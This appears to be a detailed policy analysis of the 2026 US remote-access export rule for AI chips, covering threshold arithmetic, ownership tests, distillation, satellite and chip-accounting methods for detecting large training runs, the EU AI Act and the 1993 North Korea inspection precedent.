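| GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

This threshold is low by earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 95 H100 servers draw only about 1 megawatt before cooling. The 32 racks in Jakarta total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. The 300 servers in Malaysia would total about three times the threshold if they held H100s.

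BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning separate sites that are connected physically or digitally and share work and resources as a single system. A provider therefore cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. For example, a company that rents out 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Batam as one pool is over the limit.

#### Who counts as a Chinese customer

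Besides applying the headquarters test, BIS expects sellers to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau has "direct or indirect ownership or control" of the data centre's customers. National Law Review explains that BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

These tests can give different answers. Suppose Tencent owns 15% of a Singaporean start-up whose founders control the rest. The start-up has a Chinese owner, but its ultimate parent is not Chinese. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that Chinese entities own or control. Holland & Knight write more cautiously that the BIS note "appears" to take this wider view. A cautious data centre operator will have to ask about every Chinese shareholder, and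 may turn away start-ups that the rule does not cover.

Computing done for a covered company also counts, even if that company never logs in. If a Thai firm rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Beijing, a seller with reason to know about the arrangement needs a licence to supply the data centre.

#### Chips that are already installed

A data centre might buy chips to serve a local hospital group, then rent them to a Chinese company a year later. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if another company imported the chips. National Law Review (2026) notes that a seller who ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance. The warning is easy to give and makes it hard for an operator to plead ignorance later. American companies' foreign data centres are exempt from the five-country licence requirement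 but not from section 744.24.

Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator that continues an existing service neither ships a chip nor changes how its chips are used, so BIS may struggle to penalise a data centre merely for continuing. But BIS can refuse that data centre its next chips, which will matter more to most operators than a fine.

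#### The exception for recommendation systems

Retailers and social media companies use AI to choose which products or videos to show each person. The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for such "commercial recommender systems", if the exporter files a report with BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest content. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the exception does not cover systems that include generative models.

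The exception exempts a large commercial activity that has little to do with frontier AI, but it is hard to enforce. A Chinese video company could legitimately need several thousand chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model on them at night. The hardware, the power contract and the customer's name would all be consistent with the report, so BIS would need evidence of what the chips were computing.

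### When a data centre will not answer

The rule works against an uncooperative data centre mainly by presuming that a seller knows of a forbidden use if the data centre will not or cannot supply records of its know-your-customer checks. The seller must then resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or cancel the sale. If it ships anyway, it risks the same penalties as a seller who actually knew.

The presumption applies as soon as the data centre fails to answer, so the next shipment requires a licence even if there has been no inspection. The 2022 policy on end-use checks, by contrast, has two 60-day waits.

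The rule also covers data centres that are willing to answer but legally barred from doing so. If a host government bans the disclosure of customer records to foreigners, its data centres become "unable to provide" them, and their suppliers have to apply for licences. Such a law would keep the records secret but make it harder for the data centres to buy chips, a real drawback for a country that wants to attract them. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of interfering in its trade with other countries and "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. But Beijing cannot block this rule by refusing to schedule a visit, because the sellers and data centres that have to comply are outside China.

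The pressure is weaker on a data centre operator that already has all the chips it needs, because it can stay silent until it wants to add or replace chips, which may be several years away. An honest operator can also unknowingly pass on a false answer. It may rent to a cloud company that sells time to a reseller, which serves the Singapore office of a firm whose owner is in Shenzhen. Each company knows only its own customer, so one lie along the chain is enough to make the operator's records wrong.

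### How much a tenant can do below the threshold

In a large training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the H100's peak speed is a reasonable average. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so 758 chips would perform

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The cluster would do about a ninth of that work in 90 days. That is far too little to train a frontier model by 2026 standards, but enough to train a useful one. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that rate, 758 chips would need about five months.

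The threshold also limits how fast a tenant can compute, not how much it can compute in total. A company that rented 757 H100s for a little over two years could match the estimated computation used to train GPT-4 without crossing the threshold. If it trained with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, it might need only half as long.

#### Two providers and one customer

A company in a hurry can go to more than one provider. Suppose it rents 700 H100s from a provider in Kuala Lumpur and another 700 from an unrelated provider in Osaka. Each supplies

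700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP,

which is below 12 million. Together they supply over 22 million TPP, enough for about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or a fifth of the GPT-4 estimate. The company could train a model at one site and use the other for experiments, so the two would have no need to exchange data. If it connected them to train a single model, someone could argue that they had become linked data centres, but neither provider would necessarily know.

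To find the common customer, BIS would need records from both providers that correctly identified the customer's ultimate parent, and someone would have to compare them. The company might sign one contract through a subsidiary in Singapore and the other through one in Japan. Section 744.24 leads sellers to collect this information and be ready to produce it, but it does not create a central register, and the two providers may have bought their chips from different sellers. Payment records could help if both invoices were paid from the same account, although BIS would need a reason to ask for them.

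An existing BIS reporting requirement could fill this gap. Under the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, applicants must give BIS a list of remote users who are located in China, Macau or six other countries, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered there. If every foreign data centre that rented out advanced chips filed such a list, BIS could search for a parent that appeared twice. BIS could demand a list from the Kuala Lumpur provider the next time it needed a licence under the five-country requirement, but the Osaka provider generally wouldn't need to apply for one.

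Even after finding the customer, BIS might not have found a violation, because the threshold applies to one data centre or to linked ones, and these two are not linked. A limit on each ultimate parent's total across all providers would be harder to evade, but no provider could work out that total alone, so BIS would have to calculate it.

### Whether the 2023 rule already covered rentals

BIS could also invoke an older control against the two providers. It maintains that this control applies whenever a covered company is the main user of a data centre, and that the control has no exemption for 700 chips.

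The dispute is about the words "for an entity" in section 744.23(a)(3), which contains the headquarters test from 2023. Most of the industry took them to mean a company that would receive the chips. BIS wrote in the explanation it published with the November 2026 rule that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to such companies. Holland & Knight report that BIS counts a shipment as "for" a Chinese company if that company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

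BIS's own record makes this hard to accept. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), notes that BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. The firm concludes that US export controls did not bar such remote access before November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" it.

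Later events also suggest that BIS did not believe a licence was already necessary whenever a Chinese company was the main user. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement on data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq, the statement described supplying these data centres as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. It did not mention such a licence requirement, an odd omission if BIS believed one existed. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that Lawler introduced, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress.

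BIS could reasonably reply that the 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the service, while the 2023 rule controls the shipment of the chip. It can accept that renting out a server is not an export and still require a licence to ship the server for a Chinese tenant. The word "for" is also broader than "to". The argument is fairly good where a Chinese company ordered the chips through an intermediary and had exclusive use of them, as INF Tech may have done in Jakarta. It is much weaker for a general cloud provider whose Chinese customers happened to account for 51% of its computing power, because the 2023 text mentions neither rentals nor a 50% threshold.

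National Law Review calls the new reading "regulatory prestidigitation", and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Sellers must now decide whether to report old sales. Reporting usually reduces the penalty, but it also means accepting that a practice BIS had appeared to allow for years was illegal. American courts can set aside a penalty if an agency did not give fair notice of what its rule required, so a company with good records from that period might prefer to contest the penalty in court. The new reading may be most useful to BIS as a threat in negotiations over new licences, where it does not have to persuade a judge.

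### Data centres inside the United States

National Law Review explains that section 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and that delivering a chip to an American data centre is none of these. The section therefore does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents in Virginia. A provider with data centres in both Singapore and the United States needs to watch the threshold only in Singapore.

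Restricting rentals abroad but not in the United States is easier to defend as an aid to enforcement than as a limit on China's computing power. US investigators can get a warrant for a data centre in Virginia, demand its customer records and question its managers, but they cannot do that in Johor. However, a Chinese company gets the same computing power from a rental in either place, and if it does nothing else wrong in Virginia, investigators would have no violation to pursue. Other US rules still forbid Americans to knowingly support certain weapons and military-intelligence work, but they do not stop an ordinary Chinese internet company from training a chatbot.

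The AI Diffusion Rule partly addressed this route. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes "red flag 28", a warning sign for American cloud providers. It concerned the risk that a provider might train a powerful model for a foreign company's US subsidiary, which would then send the model to its parent abroad. BIS tied the warning to a control on exporting trained models, which it has since removed.

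Chinese companies may struggle to rent computing power in American data centres, because demand there is strong and many providers will not want the attention that Chinese customers would bring. But if the new rule makes renting in South-East Asia difficult, the United States is one of the places where they could lawfully try instead.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon give BIS stronger legal authority. The AI Overwatch Act, which the Indiana Republican Jim Banks has championed in the Senate, would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that the bill would also bar Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres, a restriction that the Pennsylvania Republican Dave McCormick supports.

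As of early December 2026, these provisions are in the same unpassed defence package as the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Negotiators have not released the final text, so it is unclear whether it keeps BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP, sets a different one or leaves the number to BIS.

The Remote Access Security Act could be most useful in settling whether BIS may regulate rentals at all. BIS issued its rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but WilmerHale doubts that this law supports every part of the rule, particularly where BIS appears to require a licence for the service itself. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate has not, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

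A statute would also last longer than a rule, because it would be harder for a president to set aside. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule by announcing that it would not enforce it, and a president who wanted to trade away the remote access rule in talks with Beijing could do the same. But a new law would normally apply only from its enactment, so it is unlikely to resolve the argument about rentals made since 2023.

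### Sending the finished model home

The tenant in Johor rented the servers to obtain a file containing the trained model's weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight uses 8 bits. A file that size fits on a portable drive, and a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. The company that receives the file can make as many copies as it likes.

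Nobody can recall a trained model once its weights have been copied to another country. A government can seize a smuggled server, but deleting the weights in Johor has no effect on a copy in Shenzhen. Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, pose the same problem. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear the United States will restrict or ban their open models. The United States could forbid American companies to use them, but copies already downloaded around the world would still work.

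The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a short-lived US control on the weights of certain advanced models. The control, under classification 4E091, applied to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and whose developers kept the weights private. A related foreign direct product rule extended it to some weights that companies produced abroad on US chips. The bureau deleted both provisions in November 2026.

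The deletion matters little for small rented clusters. A training run on a cluster at the section 744.24 threshold would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the old control would not have covered the resulting model. It also did not cover open-weight models. Its main purpose was to keep the best private American models from leaving the country, and it would have let prosecutors bring an export charge against a company or employee who sent the weights abroad. Prosecutors can still use laws against theft and hacking, but those do not apply if the owner sends the weights willingly.

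The remote access rule applies to model weights only indirectly. Holland & Knight explain that a chip seller needs a licence if the computing power is above the threshold and the seller has reason to know that a data centre's customer is "providing" AI models to a Chinese company, even if the customer itself is Malaysian. The licence covers the chips, and sending the weights is not an offence under the section. A later change in the data centre's status would not affect a model that a Chinese company has already downloaded.

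The meaning of "providing" is also unclear for open-weight developers. A French company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre and publishes it has made it available to everyone in China. Read literally, the rule could therefore cover the company's chip supplier. BIS probably did not intend this and could clarify the rule after the comment period.

A company that has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Each answer takes computing power, and serving millions of users takes thousands of processors. Controls on hardware inside China can therefore limit how widely a company uses a model there, even if it trained the model abroad.

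### Training a model on another model's answers

A company can obtain some of a model's abilities through distillation, without renting a training cluster or copying any weights. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. In the original method, the new model learns to match the probabilities that the old one assigns to each possible answer. Most commercial services show only the text, so the new model learns to predict that text word by word.

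In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small open model called Alpaca to follow instructions similarly to an OpenAI model. They spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from the OpenAI model and less than $100 on computing. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 reasoning model, to make much smaller models better at mathematics and programming.

American companies allege that Chinese competitors do this to them on a larger scale. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so its account needs independent confirmation.

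If each of those answers had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations for each token and each weight in use, and DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time. To train such a model on all the answers would therefore take

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹ operations.

The cluster of 758 H100s could do that in a little over three hours. The company must already have a capable model to start from, and building that model takes most of the computing. The distilled model also learns mainly what the company's questions draw out of the original, so it can resemble the original in conversation and still fail at tasks the questions didn't cover. Even so, distillation could save a company with few chips much expensive research.

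The remote access rule does little about this. It does not define "remote access", but WilmerHale takes the term to mean using the computing power of another company's chips, typically by renting capacity. Someone who pays for a chatbot's answers is not doing that in any ordinary sense, and many of the servers that produce the answers are in the United States, which puts them outside section 744.24. The companies that sell the answers therefore have to do most of the enforcement. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China. They can limit how much a new account may ask, look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. A customer who spreads the questions over thousands of accounts in other countries is harder to spot, for much the same reason that BIS would struggle to spot a tenant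 with two providers.

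## Detecting large training runs where inspectors are not admitted

Distillation needs few chips, but training a frontier model from scratch uses tens of thousands of them for weeks or months. Those chips need a large building with a large power supply and cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph all of these in a country that refuses inspectors, but finding out what the chips are computing is much harder.

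### What a satellite image shows

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation builds its public database of large AI data centres. Its analysts find sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, or by searching images of a likely area. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

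Cooling is the most informative of these, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. It then calculates

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the power available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the number implied by a permit document.

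Epoch AI estimates a data center's IT power from the cooling equipment visible outside, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

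The method also works in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated 286 megawatts of IT power for the four buildings with many cooling towers, and left out a group of buildings with few. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign of moving blades, suggested that the site was running. One of the four buildings had not started up, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the IT power in operation at 170 megawatts.

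The images did not reveal which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred that from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia B200s at roughly 2 kilowatts each, the total would be equivalent to about 210,000 H100s. Satellite images therefore cannot show whether a hall contains Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia ones, which is the distinction that matters most to BIS.

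Satellite images are better at showing when a site was built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structure was complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, optical images are poorly suited to finding unknown sites or following what happens after they open.

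A finished building may also be short of chips. In Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, a developer turned farmland into an AI campus in about 15 months. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, an Arabic-language report on an Al Jazeera satellite investigation, puts the first phase at about 200 megawatts. The developer says the campus could eventually hold a million AI processors, but the report notes that its real capacity depends on whether the developer can get them.

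### From megawatts to chips

Suppose analysts conclude that a site draws 100 megawatts and believe that it holds H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server's other parts, the network and the cooling brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts, so

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 71,000 chips.

The number of H100s that 100 megawatts can run depends heavily on the power allowed for each chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each, which gives 67,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total power at typically 1.3 times its IT power. With Epoch's allowance for networking and a fully loaded server, this comes to about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, or 53,000 chips. The 1.9-kilowatt figure suits a site's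 maximum capacity, while 1.5 kilowatts is closer to what an efficient site draws per chip in normal use.

If the 100-megawatt figure came from counting fans, it could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. The estimate of 71,000 chips would then become a range of 51,000 to 100,000. That is precise enough to distinguish a frontier data centre from a university cluster, but too rough to show that an operator has quietly added 10,000 chips.

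### Why power does not reveal the workload

At 40% of their peak speed, 70,000 H100s perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would take 42 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the former US control on model weights. For the rest of the year they could answer customers' questions, using the same fans and giving off much the same heat from the roof. Epoch AI does not try to sort sites by purpose, and its definition covers data centres that companies use to experiment on, train or deploy models.

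Second-to-second changes in electricity use are a better clue that a data center is training a large model. During training, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results, so demand can jump by megawatts almost at once. Demand changes more gradually when the chips are answering questions from the public, because the questions arrive independently and their number follows the time of day. A passing satellite cannot record these changes, so someone would need a meter on the power line. The jumps also strain the grid, which gives operators good reason to smooth them with batteries or dummy calculations, and that would make training harder to detect.

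Newer training methods make the pattern less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. While it generates them, the chips do much the same work as when customers use a model.

Thermal images have a similar limit, because heat shows only that a lot of computers are switched on. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells such images, demonstrated its 3.5-metre resolution with a picture of cooling systems and substations at a data centre in Texas, but that site was a bitcoin mine. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal images can show a site starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it, which is plausible, though the claim comes from the seller.

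### Records, network traffic and people

Other evidence can fill some of the gaps, though much of it is easier to get in a cooperative country.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | The building, its construction dates and its cooling capacity | Chip types, users and workload |
| Thermal images | Which parts of a site are running | What the computers are doing |
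| Electricity records | Actual power use over time | Whether the load is AI, unless the readings are very frequent |
| Purchase, customs and bank records | Chip types, quantities and buyers | Where the chips are now, and any made locally |
| Network traffic | Links between sites, or heavy public use | The content of encrypted data, and work that stays inside the building |
| Employees and other informants | The workload, its purpose and its users | Sites where nobody is willing or able to talk |

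Customs records are useful where chips are imported openly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for surges in chip imports that a region's declared data centres cannot explain. They also list ways to evade this check, such as older chips, local manufacture and shell companies.

A site's external network traffic is limited evidence of a training run, because most of the data in a run moves between chips in the same building. Heavy traffic to and from millions of users suggests a public service, but light traffic is equally consistent with a training run, a weapons simulation or an idle site.

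The people who work at or supply a data centre are the best source on what it is computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a data centre depends on researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. It proposes interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips.

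Whistleblowers need a safe way to report. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. A state that refuses inspections can monitor its engineers' messages and imprison anyone who talks. The study suggests regular in-person meetings with employees to get around blocked channels, but the state would have to allow those too. Intelligence services can recruit sources or intercept messages without permission, but they may be unwilling to reveal their sources or intercepts to support a public case against a company.

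ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without know-your-customer records or something similar. The article expresses hope that the government has a credible secret estimate, but outsiders would have no way to judge how good it is.

### Sites too small to stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They rely on a single image classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The exact boundary is therefore uncertain, but there is a physical reason for it, since data centres below 5 to 10 megawatts have little use for large cooling towers. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt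 one fits in a 12-metre container.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site can power about 7,000 H100s. The remote access rule applies above 758 H100s, which would draw only about 1 megawatt. A Chinese tenant could therefore exceed the US limit many times over at a site that a satellite search might never find. Satellites can help BIS monitor the largest projects, but BIS still needs customer records for ordinary rentals.

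A state could also try to hide a large site by burying it, placing it inside a power plant or sinking it in the sea. Teague and colleagues studied undersea sites and found that thermal images would probably miss them except in calm, shallow water. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults need a technician to unplug or clean something. The construction would also be visible, since only around 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or one disguised as a factory more likely.

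### Counting chips from the factory onward

A different approach starts with the chips and does not require anyone to find the building. If investigators know how many chips factories have produced, then

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located − chips destroyed.

A hidden data centre can contain no more than the number of chips made minus the number accounted for elsewhere. Counting them is feasible because few companies make advanced chips and the memory they need. Nuclear inspectors use a similar method when they compare a plant's records with the material they can measure.

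Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how many chips can be traced from public sources. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would fill 14 data centres of 70,000 chips each, so the count only loosely limits what a state could hide. Even a 1% error in the count would be about 200,000 chips, enough to fill nearly three such data centres.

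Knowing who owns the chips also does not show where they are. According to the same study, Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the chips. Coverage has improved, and in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database included 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%.

Smuggling makes the records unreliable, because a chip in Shenzhen may still be listed as the property of a company in Bangkok. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China, enough for several large sites. Some smuggled chips could even be inside declared data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that operators could keep extra chips in secret rooms, place them openly among declared servers, or move them around during an inspection.

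Chips made in China don't appear in the foreign records. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs by March 2026, but no foreign auditor counts the chips as they leave the factory. Analysts can still estimate the maximum total from the supplies the factories need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of high-bandwidth memory, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's. A secret Chinese stockpile as large as America's is therefore implausible, but Huawei could still make enough chips for one hidden training run.

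When accounts of nuclear material give ambiguous results, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often asks to measure the whole stock again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which adapts the agency's framework to computing, quotes the agency as calling this "time consuming and costly". If a state refused to admit inspectors, they could not recount its chips.

### Verification proposals and states outside them

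Several groups of researchers have designed ways for countries to check each other's compliance with limits on AI, but these designs assume much more cooperation than export controls can rely on. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods and sort them by whose consent they need. Satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no consent from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need its approval. Location tracking and automatic reports from chips need chipmakers to take part. In a state outside the agreement, inspections are unavailable and the chip-based methods work only on imported hardware.

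Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful because physical access can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. That is a good argument for an agreement between willing states, which could start with human inspectors while engineers develop less intrusive tools. It does not apply to a state that refuses inspectors, where the only alternative to access is the tools that do not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considered systems that used only whistleblowers or only intelligence agencies. Those could operate against a state outside the agreement, but with the weaknesses already described.

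The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets the lowest limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare eight proposals, it would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. For countries that do not join, it relies on export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and restrictions on access to cloud computing. These measures could keep a country with few chips below the training limit, but a country that already had 758 H100s could exceed it in about 39 days.

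Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits fall. They do not cover how the United States and China would check each other, or how to respond to a detected violation. The second omission matters most for a state that never joined a treaty, because training a large model would not violate any commitment it had made. Foreign governments would have to decide how to respond without a treaty that settled whether they were entitled to act.

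For now, China has little reason to hide its largest sites. Huawei's campus at Horinger breaks no rule that Beijing accepts, and Huawei has published information about it. A sound test of remote detection would need an operator that expects to be punished if found and tries to hide.

### Training spread over many small sites

An operator could avoid building one conspicuous site by splitting a training run across many. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, typically every few seconds, which requires very fast connections. Low-communication methods greatly reduce the traffic between sites by letting each one train its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or more before the sites average their changes.

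In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 112 H100s on three continents. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. At six operations per weight per token, that took

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations,

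about a fortieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Much larger runs have used several sites at once, including Google's training of its first Gemini models, but those sites were large data centres with fast private links.

Prime Intellect reported that its chips were busy 96% of the time when they were all in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world. Those figures reflect only the time lost to waiting. The copies of the model also diverge between exchanges, so a distributed run may need more computation to produce an equally good model, and the extra computation tends to grow with the number of sites. It is unclear how much more a run at frontier scale would need. An operator with plenty of chips and a strong reason to hide might accept the inefficiency.

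Suppose the operator splits the 70,000 H100s among 70 sites. Each site has 1,000 chips and draws about 1.4 megawatts, far below the level at which satellites can reliably detect it. Training a model with a trillion weights requires around 16 terabytes of memory, and each site's chips have 80 terabytes. At 8 bits per weight, sending a full set of weight changes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, which is tolerable if the sites exchange results every few hours. Sites with well under 200 chips could not hold the whole model in their chips' memory, which limits how far the operator can divide the work.

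Spreading a training run across many sites hides it well from satellites but does little to hide it from chip accounting, because the operator still has to obtain 70,000 chips. The operator also needs 70 buildings, power connections and repair crews, so more people could reveal the project. Network traffic becomes more useful as evidence too, since it is unusual for dozens of sites to exchange terabytes on the same schedule. But if all the sites are in one state that refuses inspections, foreign agencies would have to tap that state's domestic network to notice the pattern.

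### Access to the European market

The European Union can learn about some foreign training runs by making information a condition of sale. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, regardless of where they are based or where they trained the models. These companies must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most companies based outside the EU also need a representative there.

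The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 70,000 H100s would reach that number in a little over four days. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and its enforcement powers began in August 2026. It can demand documents, including the amount of computing power and energy used in training, and evaluate the model. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European officials can therefore get information about a workload in Inner Mongolia without going there. They cannot inspect the data centre to confirm it, but they would have reason to question a declared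 figure that did not fit the site's power capacity.

A provider that stays out of the EU market has no obligations to the AI Office, but officials can act against European companies instead. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there takes on the model provider's duties.

An Italian privacy case shows the limits of this kind of pressure. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. None of this affected DeepSeek's training in China or the copies of its open models that people had already downloaded.

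The AI Act also exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The EU can use market access to influence a company that wants European customers, but not a government laboratory that keeps its model to itself.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The best-known case of a state refusing an inspection after outsiders found evidence against it is North Korea. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, but the mix of isotopes in samples the inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex pointed to several rounds of separation over several years. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste and that North Korea had tried to disguise.

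On 9 February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both sites, which would go beyond routine visits to declared facilities. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions.

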